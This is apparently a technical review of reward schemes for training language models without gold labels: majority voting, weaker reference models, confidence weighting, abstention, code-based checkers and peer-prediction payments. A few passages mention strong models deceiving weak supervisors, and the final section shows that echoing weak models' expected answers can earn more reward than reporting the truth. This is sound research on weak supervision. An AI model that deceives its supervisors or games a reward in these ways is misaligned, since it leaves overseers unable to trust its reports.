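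Majority voting pushes the target's accuracy much closer to 0% or 100% than using a single sample would. If a reference is right in 30% of its samples, the majority of 12 samples is right only 8% of the time. If the policy is right in 80% of its samples, the majority of 12 is right 99% of the time.

Suppose that, on one question, the policy of those two models has a 0.8 chance of answering correctly and the reference has a 0.3 chance. If the reference is fixed, its target is nearly always wrong, and the policy's chance falls toward zero. Under joint training the policy's chance also falls at first, but the reference's chance rises, initially 1.8 times as fast. The reference also starts closer to 0.5. By the theorem's equations, the policy has fallen only to about 0.73 when the reference passes 0.5. From then on, each model trains the other toward the right answer.

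With the policy at 0.6 and the reference at 0.3, the policy drops below 0.5 first, and both models end up wrong. Self-voting would have succeeded, because under the same assumptions it turns any chance above 0.5 into certainty.

Under the theorem, both models end up right if their starting chances of being right sum to more than 1, and both end up wrong if the sum is less than 1. When one model starts above 0.5 and the other below, both end up on the side of the one further from 0.5. The proof gives each model a score that depends only on how far its chance is from 0.5, and shows that the difference between the two scores stays constant during training. A model's score is zero when its chance is 0.5, so the model that started with the lower score must get there first.

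| Policy's chance | Reference's chance | Self-voting | Fixed reference | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

When the policy is stronger than its references, most disagreements look like the first two rows, where self-voting is at least as good as either alternative. A reference helps only on questions that the weaker model usually gets right and the stronger one usually gets wrong.

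The paper's example favors joint training. On half the questions, one model has a 0.9 chance of answering correctly and the other has a 0.2 chance, and on the other half the chances are swapped. Self-voting leaves each model right on half the questions, and so would a fixed reference. Joint training gets all of them right because 0.9 + 0.2 is more than 1. But these models are equally strong overall and have opposite strengths, and a weak reference rarely complements a strong policy this well.

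The car wash question shows how joint training can harm a policy that is usually right. A policy that answers "drive" in seven of eight samples is right with probability 0.875, so it needs a partner that is right with probability above 0.125. Most of the models that Wunderlich tested never got the question right, and such a partner would probably teach the policy to answer "walk".

### What the theorem leaves out

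The theorem treats each question as if the model trained on nothing else. In a real batch, at least in self-voting on mathematics, nearly all of the change in a policy's answer to a question comes from training on the other questions. So a policy at 0.6 with a reference at 0.3 might still improve on a question, if what it learns from the others carries over to it.

It also assumes that both models learn equally fast. The paper's equations allow different rates. With 12 samples, the 0.6 and 0.3 case ends well if the reference learns more than about four times as fast as the policy, and the 0.8 and 0.3 case ends badly if the policy learns more than about 2.4 times as fast as the reference. A fixed reference is the extreme case of a slow one, with a learning rate of zero. A developer worried about losing correct minority answers could try training the reference faster than the policy, but nobody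 seems to have tested this with models of unequal strength. Yang, Bian and colleagues used the same learning rate setting for both models, but a 3B and a 7B model may still change their answers at different speeds.

The third simplification merges all wrong answers into one, which turns every question into a yes/no question. On an open-ended problem, a reference that is right 30% of the time can still give the right answer more often than any other if its mistakes are scattered. A wrong target also has no effect when none of the policy's samples match it. The theorem therefore underestimates fixed references in mathematics and is more realistic for questions with few options.

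Under the theorem, the two models end up agreeing on everything if training continues forever without GRPO's limits on how far the policy can move. At the end of the actual runs, the majority answers of partners from the same family agreed on 79.8% of questions, and those of partners from different families on 68.4%. Training stopped long before it reached the outcomes in the table, so the theorem is a better guide to the direction of the risk than to its size.

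This gap between theory and practice affects how to interpret the main result. The theorem implies that a stronger policy should seldom do better with a weaker partner than with self-voting, yet Qwen2.5-7B did better with either partner. One possible reason is that training with a partner was more stable, since self-voting collapsed late in this model's training.

*Co-rewarding* takes a middle option, using a slowly updated copy of the policy as the reference. The reference's targets improve with the policy, but a sudden drift in the policy affects them only gradually. When Yang, Bian and colleagues reran the method on Qwen2.5-7B, it reached 55.8%, the same as the fixed 3B model. It did better than self-voting on two of their four models and worse on the other two. However, a copy of the policy isn't a weaker model in the usual sense, and it probably shares most of the policy's misconceptions.

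A developer can estimate which questions each option puts at risk by sampling the policy and the reference a dozen times on each of a few hundred gold-labeled questions. A fixed reference puts at risk the questions that the policy usually gets right and the reference usually gets wrong. Joint training puts at risk only those of them where the policy's and the reference's chances of being right sum to less than 1. If that is most of them, training the reference gives little protection.

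### A fixed panel that may not have been weaker

Liu's fine-tuning experiments used a fixed panel of three models, Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mathstral-7B, whose consensus recovered most of the gain from gold labels. Liu doesn't report the panel's accuracy, so we can't tell whether it was weaker than either the 1.5B or the 7B policy.

The larger policy also wasn't stronger at the start. Liu used a base model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and it scored 50.5% on MATH-500. The 1.5B policy had that training and scored 55%. The experiment shows that consensus works with a larger model, but it doesn't test a panel weaker than its policy.

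Liu tried a clearly stronger policy, the instruction-trained version of the 7B model, which started at 76%. No reward changed its accuracy, not even gold labels, so that run can't show whether the consensus would have helped or hurt.

The results on grade-school mathematics, the training subject, also show how noisy single runs are. The consensus raised the 7B policy's accuracy by 5.7 points, while gold labels raised it by only 1.7. Liu also leaves reinforcement learning for future work. The results are therefore evidence about whether a consensus can replace gold labels, but much weaker evidence about whether to keep the references fixed or train them jointly.

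### A weaker teacher with a difficulty filter

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, give another reason to consider a fixed reference, which is that a developer can filter its answers before training. They first trained a model on gold-labeled MATH problems and collected the ones it kept failing. Another model then wrote new problems on the same concepts, and a teacher model supplied answers because there were no gold labels. The teacher was usually a strong reasoning model, but in one experiment they used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which they describe as generally weaker, to label problems for Qwen2.5-7B.

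They kept a problem only if at least half of the teacher's samples gave the same answer. From these, they kept the problems on which the student matched the teacher's answer in roughly 25% to 75% of its own samples. The second filter was mainly meant to select problems of the right difficulty, but it also removes many wrong labels, because a student rarely makes exactly the same mistake as its teacher.

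Liang and colleagues measured this by applying the filters to MATH-500, where they could check the teacher's labels against gold ones. They used only the lower limit of the difficulty filter.

| Labels | Questions left | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from the teacher | 500 | 80.6% |
| The teacher's most common answer | 500 | 85.4% |
| Same, if it covers more than half of the samples | 444 | 94.4% |
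| Same, if the student also gives it at least 25% of the time | 407 | 97.5% |

The last filter removed 37 questions, and the percentages imply that about 15 of them had wrong labels. About ten wrong labels remained. These are the most dangerous for reinforcement learning, because the student already makes the same mistakes in at least a quarter of its samples. The filter would remove the car wash question, since the policy answers "walk" only one time in eight.

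The filter also removed about 22 questions with correct labels that the student rarely matched, and these may include the problems where the student could learn the most from a teacher. The 97.5% may also be too high for the new problems, because people wrote the MATH-500 questions and a model wrote the new ones, some of which may have no sensible answer.

The "weaker" teacher led the student on seven of the nine scores the researchers report from before this training. The student led only on geometry (66.8% against 63.0%) and the AIME 2024 competition (13.8% against 7.2%), so only those two scores are relevant to whether a weaker teacher can help a stronger student.

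After training, the student scored 67.5% in geometry and 17.5% on AIME 2024, so the teacher's labels didn't lower its accuracy toward the teacher's. In the main experiments, a student that kept training on only the original gold-labeled problems reached 14.5% on AIME 2024, and one with a stronger teacher reached 18.3%. The weaker teacher seems to have provided most of the stronger teacher's benefit on AIME, although the test has only 30 problems.

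This training also mixed the new problems with the original gold-labeled ones, which a developer without gold labels couldn't do. The gold labels may have limited the harm from the remaining wrong labels. The filter needs only samples from the two models, so a developer without gold labels could still apply it to any fixed reference before training.

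## Weighting references by confidence and letting them abstain

Liang and colleagues' filter made a teacher's labels more accurate by discarding the doubtful ones. A developer can also keep every question and give more weight to more confident references, or ignore the references when the policy's own answer seems reliable. All these methods need some sign of doubt, such as a low confidence score or a split vote. They help least on questions like the car wash one, where many models give the same wrong answer every time.

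### Weighting votes by confidence

Suppose the car wash question has three references. Two are "walk" with 55% confidence, and one is "drive" with 95% confidence. A plain majority vote gives "walk". The standard correction weights each vote by its log odds, ln(c / (1 − c)), where c is the vote's confidence. Each "walk" then weighs 0.20 and the "drive" weighs 2.94, so "drive" wins. If the two "walk" references had 90% confidence instead, each would weigh 2.20, and "walk" would win by 4.39 to 2.94.

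With two possible answers, no other rule does better if the references err independently and their confidence scores are accurate. Raw confidences make poor weights. In the first case, they add up to 1.10 for "walk" and 0.95 for "drive", so the two low-confidence votes would win.

The scores also have to be calibrated, meaning that answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and this has to hold on trap questions like the car wash one as well as on average. Suppose a reference gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence and gets 900 right, but gets 45 of the 50 trap questions among them wrong. Its 90% scores are calibrated overall, but on those trap questions its answers are right only 10% of the time. Weighting can then turn a right target into a wrong one. If two references say "drive" at 60% and a third says "walk" at 95%, the majority is right, but a vote weighted by log-odds picks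 "walk".

Developers often measure a model's confidence by sampling it repeatedly and counting how often it gives the same answer. By this measure, the 33 models that were wrong in all ten of Wunderlich's repeats would be 100% confident, and the formula would give them infinite weight. Before weighting votes, a developer should therefore use gold labels to compare confidence with accuracy on the types of question the references tend to miss.

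### What confidence weighting has gained

Most of the evidence comes from self-voting. SCOPE, a method from Wang, Wang and colleagues' *Beyond Majority Voting*, weights each sample by how sharply the model's probabilities concentrate on a few tokens, averaged over each reasoning step and then over all the steps. It also splits each question's 64 samples into subgroups with their own targets, so more than one answer can be rewarded. The researchers tested each part without the other. The table gives accuracy on two 30-problem competitions.

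| Target | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain majority | 16.5% | 9.9% | 47.1% | 27.4% |
| Confidence-weighted majority | 16.7% | 11.1% | 47.9% | 26.9% |
| Subgroups without confidence | 20.4% | 11.8% | 47.7% | 28.4% |
| Both | 22.5% | 14.9% | 52.7% | 31.0% |

Confidence weighting had almost no effect by itself. The full method was better than plain voting in 15 of 16 comparisons. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, where it scored 1.3 points lower.

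Mehrish and Vascon found the same pattern with CoRE. Their method groups a policy's 64 samples by answer, then scores each group by its size, by how similar its members' reasoning is, and by the average log-probability of their tokens. They worked out when a right answer from n samples can beat a wrong answer from a larger group of m samples. Roughly, it wins if

similarity in the right group / similarity in the wrong group > (m − 1) / (n − 1) × exp(−δ / 0.25)

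Here δ is the right group's lead in average log-probability per token. If 8 samples are right, 24 share a wrong answer, and the two groups are equally confident, the right group's reasoning has to be 3.3 times as similar for its answer to win. That can't happen, because CoRE's similarity scores only range from 0.55 to 1. Similarity alone could still overturn a closer vote, such as 13 to 8.

In the experiments, the confidence gap cut the required ratio to about 0.29 of its original size. Eight correct samples could then outweigh 24 wrong ones even if their reasoning was slightly less similar. But the formula doesn't depend on which group is right, so 8 wrong samples can also outweigh 24 correct ones if the wrong samples are more confident.

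Across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, CoRE raised accuracy by 21.7 points on average, compared with 20.4 for plain self-voting. Weighting votes by confidence without using similarity gained about 20.5 points. CoRE's advantage was clearest on hard problems from the MATH dataset, where it beat confidence weighting alone in 13 of 14 comparisons.

These results may not carry over to a panel of different references. Log-probabilities from separately trained models aren't on a common scale, and some companies don't release them. References could also give similar reasoning more because they were trained similarly than because the argument is sound.

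Under GRPO, lowering the reward for matching a doubtful consensus from 1 to 0.5 doesn't make the question count for less, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the difference. If six of eight samples match, each matching sample gets an advantage of +0.58 either way. CoRE avoids this by multiplying the question's loss, rather than its reward, by a measure of how well the samples agree.

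### Learning how much to trust each reference

A developer can give each reference a fixed weight instead of relying on confidence scores. Liu weighted the votes of a four-model panel by each member's measured accuracy. The results stayed within about a point of the plain majority vote on every benchmark, and on GPQA they were slightly worse (34.8% against 35.9%). Accuracy weights might matter more for a panel of very unequal models.

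Measuring accuracy requires gold labels, so RAVEN, the method in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka et al., 2025), learns how much weight to give each weak model while the strong model trains. The target is a weighted average of the weak models' predictions. Training alternates between adjusting the strong model's last layer and adjusting these weights, both to reduce the mismatch between the strong model's predictions and the target. The weak models had trained on data that differed from the task's, such as images from other hospitals, so some were much less reliable than others.

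On three image tasks, the strong model averaged 49.7% accuracy with equal weights on the weak models and 51.5% with learned weights, against 81.2% with gold labels. In a text experiment, models with half a billion parameters taught a 7-billion-parameter model to classify Amazon reviews. Its accuracy was 67.6% with equal weights, 70.2% with learned weights and 70.8% with gold labels. The most accurate weak model usually got the largest weight, even though training used no gold labels.

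That probably works because accurate labels are easier for a good pretrained model to fit. But training can also reduce the mismatch by giving more weight to whichever weak model already agrees with the strong one. Jeon and colleagues guard against this by first training with equal weights on examples where all the weak models agree. An agreement reward would have the same problem if a developer adjusted the weights to increase the policy's reward, because the weights would shift toward the reference most like the policy, including in its mistakes.

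RAVEN also gives each weak model one weight for the whole task, so it can't give one reference more weight on chemistry and another more weight on questions like the car wash one. A version with separate weights for each example did worse, which Jeon and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of optimizing so many weights.

### Abstaining when the references disagree

A developer can also train only on questions where the references agree. Under GRPO, the developer can either leave out the other questions or, for each of them, give every sample the same reward, which produces no update.

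Agreement among models predicts accuracy well in some subjects and poorly in others. The table shows how often Liu's four-model panel was right at each level of required agreement.

| Questions | Accuracy on all | All four agree: share kept | All four agree: accuracy | At least three agree: share kept | At least three agree: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 97.9% |
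| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 71.8% | 88.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 50.0% | 100% |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% | 31.3% | 69.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 77.7% | 55.9% |

The panel was unanimous on 85% of the MATH-500 problems and almost always right on them. On GPQA, it was unanimous on only 26 of the 198 questions and got 20 of them right. Two of the six errors were only formatting mismatches, so its accuracy was closer to 85%. Its perfect score on AIME 2024 comes from just ten problems. On MMLU-Pro, unanimous answers were wrong 30% of the time, and requiring unanimity can't filter out these shared errors.

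Agreement also predicted correctness for code. On HumanEval+, programs passed the tests 95.2% of the time when all four models' programs behaved alike, and 52.9% when they didn't.

Unanimity can be badly misleading. On the car wash question, three of Wunderlich's models picked at random would all answer "walk" 49% of the time and all give the correct answer, "drive", less than 1% of the time. When such a panel is unanimous, it is wrong about 99% of the time.

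Liu also found that consistency across repeated samples of one model separated right from wrong answers better than agreement among different models, although the different models were more accurate together. A developer could therefore use the panel to choose the target and each reference's consistency to help decide whether to abstain. A developer could also ask more models before abstaining. Liu accepted an answer if two models agreed on it and otherwise asked two more. This matched the full panel's accuracy on MATH-500 with an average of 2.2 calls per problem instead of four.

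Abstention can also be partial. In *PaceReasoner*, Jia, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer briefly by rewarding it for matching the answers it gives after long reasoning. They weight that target by the vote margin, so a 7–5 vote gets a weight of 0.17 and a tie gets zero. When the margin is small, the reward relies mostly on the consensus of all the samples. They warn that a confidently wrong consensus can still reinforce errors.

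### Comparing the labels with the policy

Better labels don't necessarily help a policy that is better still. Suppose three references and a policy that is 80% accurate answer 1,000 questions.

| References | Questions | References' consensus right | Policy right | Change if the policy copies the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 500 | 460 (92%) | 475 (95%) | −15 |
| Two agree | 300 | 195 (65%) | 225 (75%) | −30 |
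| None agree | 200 | 60 (30%) | 100 (50%) | −40 |

Copying the consensus on every question would lower the policy's accuracy from 80% to 71.5%. If the developer keeps only the unanimous questions, the number of wrong targets falls from 285 to 40, and copying lowers accuracy by 1.5 points instead of 8.5. The remaining labels are still less accurate than the policy's own answers to those questions. If the policy were right on only 85% of the unanimous questions, copying the same labels would give it 35 more correct answers.

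So the labels' accuracy matters only relative to the policy's accuracy on the same questions. Policies tend to do best on the questions that references agree on, because those are mostly the easy ones. A developer who compares the labels' 92% accuracy with the policy's overall accuracy of 80% will wrongly expect a gain.

This comparison needs gold labels, and a small sample may not be enough. Among 300 unanimous questions, a three-point accuracy gap is nine questions, which could easily be chance if the policy and the consensus differ in correctness on 30 of the 300.

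Training usually stops before the policy copies the reference answers, so the policy may still improve. To do so, it has to learn something more general than the answers themselves, and the unanimous questions provide limited material for that. If each sample has a 95% chance of being right, all eight samples match a correct target about 66% of the time, and the question then produces no update.

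### Generalizing from easy questions to hard ones

Abstention limits the training signal to questions the references can answer. Any improvement on harder questions has to come from easy-to-hard generalization, in which training on easy questions makes a model better at hard ones. In the example, a policy that loses 15 correct answers by copying the unanimous answers has to gain 15 on the other 500 questions to break even.

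In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by self-voting on one set of unlabeled competition problems and tested it on others to measure transfer. MATH-500 was the easiest set and AIME 2024 the hardest, with AMC in between.

| Training problems | Accuracy on AMC | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 7.7% |
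| MATH-500 | 43.2% | 10.8% |
| The test problems themselves, without labels | 48.9% | 15.8% |

Training on the easier MATH-500 problems gave about 70% of the possible gain on AMC, but less than 40% on AIME, the hardest of the three. However, the targets came from the policy itself rather than from weaker references.

Liu's fine-tuning experiments used outside references but did not let them abstain. Training on grade-school mathematics carried over to MATH-500, but less well to GPQA. The 7B policy gained 2.7 points with either consensus or gold labels, while the 1.5B policy lost 0.7 points with consensus labels and gained 0.7 with gold labels. When even gold labels on easy questions barely help, the choice of questions limits the gain more than the references do.

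Jeon and colleagues ran the closest test of abstention. They trained the strong model only on images where all the weak models agreed, then tested it on every kind of image. It averaged 50.1%, compared with 49.8% when trained on all the images with equal weights, so dropping the disputed images made little difference. Training on the agreed images first and then on all the images with learned weights reached 52.0%, so the disputed images did contain useful information.

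In these experiments, "easy" mostly means that models get the question right. The car wash question is easy for people, but references often agree on the wrong answer, so an abstention rule will classify it as an easy question with a reliable label.

### Abstaining when the policy is sure

The developer can also ignore the references on questions the policy probably knows. This is meant to protect its correct minority answers.

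Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train a strong model to predict whether it can answer a question. They have it answer questions from another dataset with gold labels, record which answers are right, and train a classifier on those results. When the classifier's score, P(IK) ("probability that I know"), is above 0.8, they use the strong model's own answer as the training label. Otherwise they keep the weak model's label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions.

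They used Qwen-14B as the strong model and trained the classifier on ARC, a set of school science questions. The tasks were yes/no versions of SciQ (science), BoolQ (reading) and CosmosQA (commonsense). The table also includes Burns and colleagues' confidence loss.

| Weak model and task | Weak model | Ordinary training | Confidence loss | Selective training | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
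| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 83.8% | 88.1% | 89.5% | 90.6% | 93.4% |
| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9% | 80.9% | 82.5% | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1% | 81.4% | 81.3% | 83.9% | 89.7% |

Selective training beat ordinary training every time, by about 2.5 points with the stronger of the two weak models. Most of the gain came from choosing between labels, since removing the classifier lowered accuracy more than removing the adjustment for similar questions. The advantage over other methods was sometimes tiny, as on BoolQ with Qwen-1.8B, where a different loss function reached 83.3%.

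The method depends on the classifier working on new kinds of question. Lang and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that the classifier scores a question the model can answer above one it can't. Guessing would give 50%. The classifier trained on ARC reached 89% on SciQ and about 80% on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but 64% on Winogrande, a harder commonsense test. On GSM8K's grade-school mathematics it reached 47.7%, and even a classifier trained on GSM8K reached only 69%. The researchers describe the results as showing a degree of generalization across tasks and difficulties, but the mathematics result is evidence against this.

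A poor classifier reinforces the policy's own errors. Suppose the policy is 80% accurate and the classifier marks 600 of 1,000 questions as known. If the policy is right on 95% of those, 30 wrong answers become training labels. If the classifier is only guessing, the number rises to 120. The policy's own labels may still be better on average than labels from references that are 60% accurate, but training on them is close to self-voting and adds no outside information. The references can't correct the errors among those 600 questions, even when every reference is right.

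The policy's firmly held misconceptions are the most likely to get through. Lang and colleagues also cite evidence that strong models may deceive weak supervisors, and they caution that the classifier may not be robust for future models.

With both abstention rules, the references determine the reward only when they agree with each other and the policy is unsure. A weaker model is most likely to teach a stronger one something on these questions. There may be few of them, and the policy still needs to produce the right answer in some of its samples.

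### Replacing a doubtful vote with an outside check

Confidence and agreement are indirect evidence that an answer is right. Some tasks allow a more direct check, which a weak model may be able to run even on a problem it can't solve.

In Liao and colleagues' main method, a second model reads each of the policy's solutions and writes a short Python program to test its calculations. If the program's output matches the solution's final answer, that solution gets five votes instead of one. Suppose 30 solutions give the same wrong answer and 12 give the right one. If 3 of the wrong solutions and 8 of the right ones pass the check, the right answer wins by 44 votes to 42.

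With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the policy, the method reached 20.8% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% for plain self-voting. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 73.0% to 74.6%. The method scored higher in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, although many of the gains were small.

The checking model was a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model that scores only 1.7% on AIME, well below the policy's 7.7% before training. This is good evidence that a weaker model can help supervise a stronger one, at least when it can run code for part of the work. When the same checker ran no code, the policy reached only 18.3%. A half-billion-parameter coding model was too unreliable and could make the targets less stable than plain voting did.

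Giving extra votes to samples that pass the check works better than rejecting those that fail, because the checker was right only about 73% of the time. Suppose 30 samples give the right answer but all fail the check, while one wrong sample passes. If a pass counts as five votes, the right answer wins 30 to 5. If only passing samples count, the wrong answer becomes the target.

Liao and colleagues also tested the method on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, using a program that solves logical constraints. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5%, while plain self-voting lowered it to 48.6%. A program is less useful when the mistake comes before the calculation. For example, it can confirm that walking 50 meters to a car wash takes under a minute, but it won't account for the need to bring the car unless the checking model includes that requirement.

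When no program can check the answers, a developer can train a model to check them. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, train a corrector on gold-labeled questions to score solutions from 0 to 9. They emphasize cases where the most common answer is wrong or a less common one is right. The corrector's reward depends on how close its score is to the truth, so it loses more reward for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. The researchers then freeze the corrector and use it on new, unlabeled questions.

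The corrector first checks the policy's most common answer. If it rejects that answer, it checks the next most common one, and if it rejects both, all samples get a reward of 0. In one of the paper's examples, 18 of 32 samples share a wrong answer, 10 are right and 4 give other wrong answers. Under plain voting, each of the 18 gets an advantage of +0.88 and each right sample gets −1.13. If the corrector rejects the common answer and accepts the right one, each right sample gets +1.48 and each of the others gets −0.67.

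Shen and colleagues compared the two rewards on the same 92,160 solutions to MATH-500 problems. Wrong rewards fell from 5,100 to 3,365. Wrong solutions that earned a reward fell by 73%, although more right solutions went unrewarded. Filters based only on the vote margin reduced rewarded wrong solutions by a similar amount but lost more correct rewards. Final accuracy rose by only 0.8 points in this run, because plain self-voting was already within about 1.3 points of training with gold labels.

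The corrector helped in all nine configurations, and its size mattered. On the AMC 2023 competition, Qwen3-1.7B gained 1.0 point over self-voting with a corrector of its own size and 3.3 points with a 4-billion-parameter one. Most of the correctors were at least as large as the policy, so the results provide little evidence about weaker ones. Training the correctors also mattered. On one set of solutions, the corrector accepted 52% of wrong answers before training and 18% afterward.

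Developing a corrector uses up gold labels that the developer may need for something else. Shen and colleagues set aside 130 of the 500 MATH problems to develop theirs. A developer who sets aside 130 of 300 labeled questions has 170 left for checking the trained policy. If 5% of those resemble the car wash question, that is only eight or nine examples.

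## Paying an answer for what it predicts instead of for matching

Confidence weights and abstention change the target, but the policy still earns its reward by matching that target. Researchers who study surveys and crowdsourcing have developed scoring rules that reward something else. One favors the answer that is more common than people expected, and another rewards an answer for helping to predict what someone else said. In principle, either could reward a correct minority answer.

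### Picking the answer that beats expectations

Most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the capital is Harrisburg. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed asking each person for an answer and a guess at how many others will give it. The group's verdict is the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call the surprisingly popular answer.

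They explain the rule with two possible worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% of people would say yes. It isn't, and 60% say yes. People know both percentages but don't know which world they live in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. The actual share is 60%, so "yes" gets fewer votes than predicted and "no" gets more, which makes "no" the winner with 40% of the vote.

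Asking people how confident they are wouldn't be enough. Prelec and colleagues constructed idealized versions of this question and of another, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is), in which the votes and the confidence are the same for both questions.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
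| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

Any formula that uses only votes and confidence gives the same verdict on both questions, so it gets one of them wrong. A formula that also uses the predictions can distinguish the two questions.

The proof for yes/no questions assumes an unlimited number of respondents who reason perfectly from shared background knowledge. With more than two options, several answers can be chosen more often than predicted. The version for that case also assumes that the people who choose an answer think it more likely to be correct than anyone else does. If the respondents' evidence is misleading, the rule can't correct for that.

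Across 490 questions, the surprisingly popular rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on trivia, where most predictions were close to an even split, so few answers could be surprising. Judging art prices gave the result closest to a shared misconception. The average art professional had a 30% chance of recognizing a $100,000 work as worth more than $30,000, but a majority vote had only a 10% chance, because everyone relied on the same knowledge that most art is cheap. The rule corrected this by accepting "expensive" once about 25% of people voted for it.

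The car wash question shows that the rule works only if the models that are right know that most others are wrong. Of Wunderlich's 53 models, 42 (79%) answered "walk". Suppose those 42 expect 95% of models to say "walk", and the 11 that answered "drive" expect 75% to say it. The average prediction for "walk" is then 91%, more than its actual share, so "drive" wins. But if every model expects 95% of the others to agree with it, the average prediction for "walk" is 76%, less than its actual share, and "walk" wins.

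A worse problem is that the rule rewards any dissent when the panel is small and confident. Suppose three references all answer "walk" and expect nearly everyone to agree, and the policy answers "drive". "Drive" gets one vote of four, or 25%, when the predicted share was perhaps 3%, so it wins. "Take a taxi" would win in the same way. Reinforcement learning under this rule would probably teach the policy to give odd answers.

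### The rule with language models

Ai, Pan and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on language models in *Beyond Majority Voting*, the study of when one strong model should outweigh a panel (not the similarly titled paper that introduced SCOPE). They built 16 panels of four models, one from each of four families. On MMLU, which consists of four-option exam questions, the rule scored below a majority vote for all 16 panels, by 2.3 points on average. On UltraFeedback, where models choose the better of two chat responses, it scored above the majority for 15 of 16, by 1.5 points on average. Four voters often tie when choosing between two options, so some of that gain may come from breaking ties better.

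The researchers suggest that language models have fewer of the systematic biases that the rule corrects in human crowds. But they calculated the models' predictions from how often the models' answers coincided over the whole dataset, with the options shuffled, instead of asking the models for them. Such predictions mostly reflect how accurate each model is in general, and they can't show that a model expects the others to fail on a particular question. The Philadelphia example depends on that knowledge, so this is a weak test of the original idea.

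Ai and colleagues also proposed an inverse version, which uses the predictions that a different answer from each model would have implied. It beat majority voting on 46 of 48 combinations of panel and dataset, but helped much less with shared errors. On 13,886 MMLU questions where at least two of the four strongest models had picked the same wrong option, the majority was right 17.2% of the time and the inverse rule 18.7%. Weighting each model by an accuracy estimated without labels reached 24.8%, about what guessing among four options would score.

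### How peer prediction pays an answer

Prelec and colleagues also describe a way to score individual answers, called the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards honesty. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual vote share to its predicted share. In the idealized Philadelphia question, "no" gets 33% of the vote and was predicted to get 19%, so it scores about 0.55, while "yes" scores −0.19. This method does reward a correct minority answer, but someone has to predict the vote shares.

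Qiu and colleagues use a separate model for this, which can be much smaller than the models it scores. One model's answer is the source and another's is the target. The scorer estimates the probability of the target's answer with and without seeing the source's answer, and the source earns

payment = log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the probability from 50% to 80%, the source gets a reward of ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If it lowers the probability to 20%, the source gets a penalty of 0.92. Each model takes a turn as the source for every other model. An answer that differs from the target's can still be rewarded if it shows where the target is likely to go wrong. Qiu and colleagues expect this to favor stronger models, because someone who gets a tricky problem right can often guess which mistake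 others will make.

In the implementation, the scorer reads a prompt about two students, Alice and Bob, who answer questions independently. The prompt includes both students' answers to three earlier questions, then Alice's answer to the new one. The program calculates how likely the scorer would be to write Bob's actual answer, word for word. Most answers are 300 to 1,000 words long, so the reasoning affects the reward much more than the final answer does.

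### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem assumes that all models and scorers share a prior, meaning they assign the same probabilities to every combination of answers. Then, if the other models answer honestly and the scorers report their true probabilities, no model can raise its expected reward by distorting its own answer. No other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected reward.

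The proof uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable tells you about another. An honest source's average reward for predicting a target's answer equals the mutual information between their answers. Distorting the source's answer can't add information about the target's, so it can't raise the average reward.

The guarantee doesn't rule out other equilibria that earn the same reward. For instance, every model could swap "yes" and "no", and the scorers could learn to read the answers that way. The proof also considers only distortions that depend on the model's own answer, so it doesn't cover a strong model that may know what weak models will say and reports their answer instead of its own.

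Qiu and colleagues' second theorem does not assume a shared prior. It shows that honesty is approximately the best strategy if there are enough models and scorers, with their beliefs drawn from the same population. For example, if a question has four options, nobody gives any option less than a 1% chance, and a developer wants 95% confidence that lying gains at most half a nat, the formula gives about 1,300 models and 1,300 scorers. This is a sufficient condition, so fewer may work, but the paper's training experiment used four models and one scorer.

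### When the payment favors the truth

A simple example shows how much the form of the answer matters. Each question has two possible answers, equally likely to be right. Weak models are right 90% of the time on half of the questions. The other half are traps, on which they are right only 30% of the time. A strong model knows the right answer and recognizes the traps. Its reports are scored on how well they predict a weak model's answers, and the scorer has learned how the two are related.

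| What the strong model reports | Mean payment, in nats |
|---|---|
| The right answer alone | 0.020 |
| The answer most weak models would give | 0.193 |
| The right answer, with a remark on whether the question is a trap | 0.225 |

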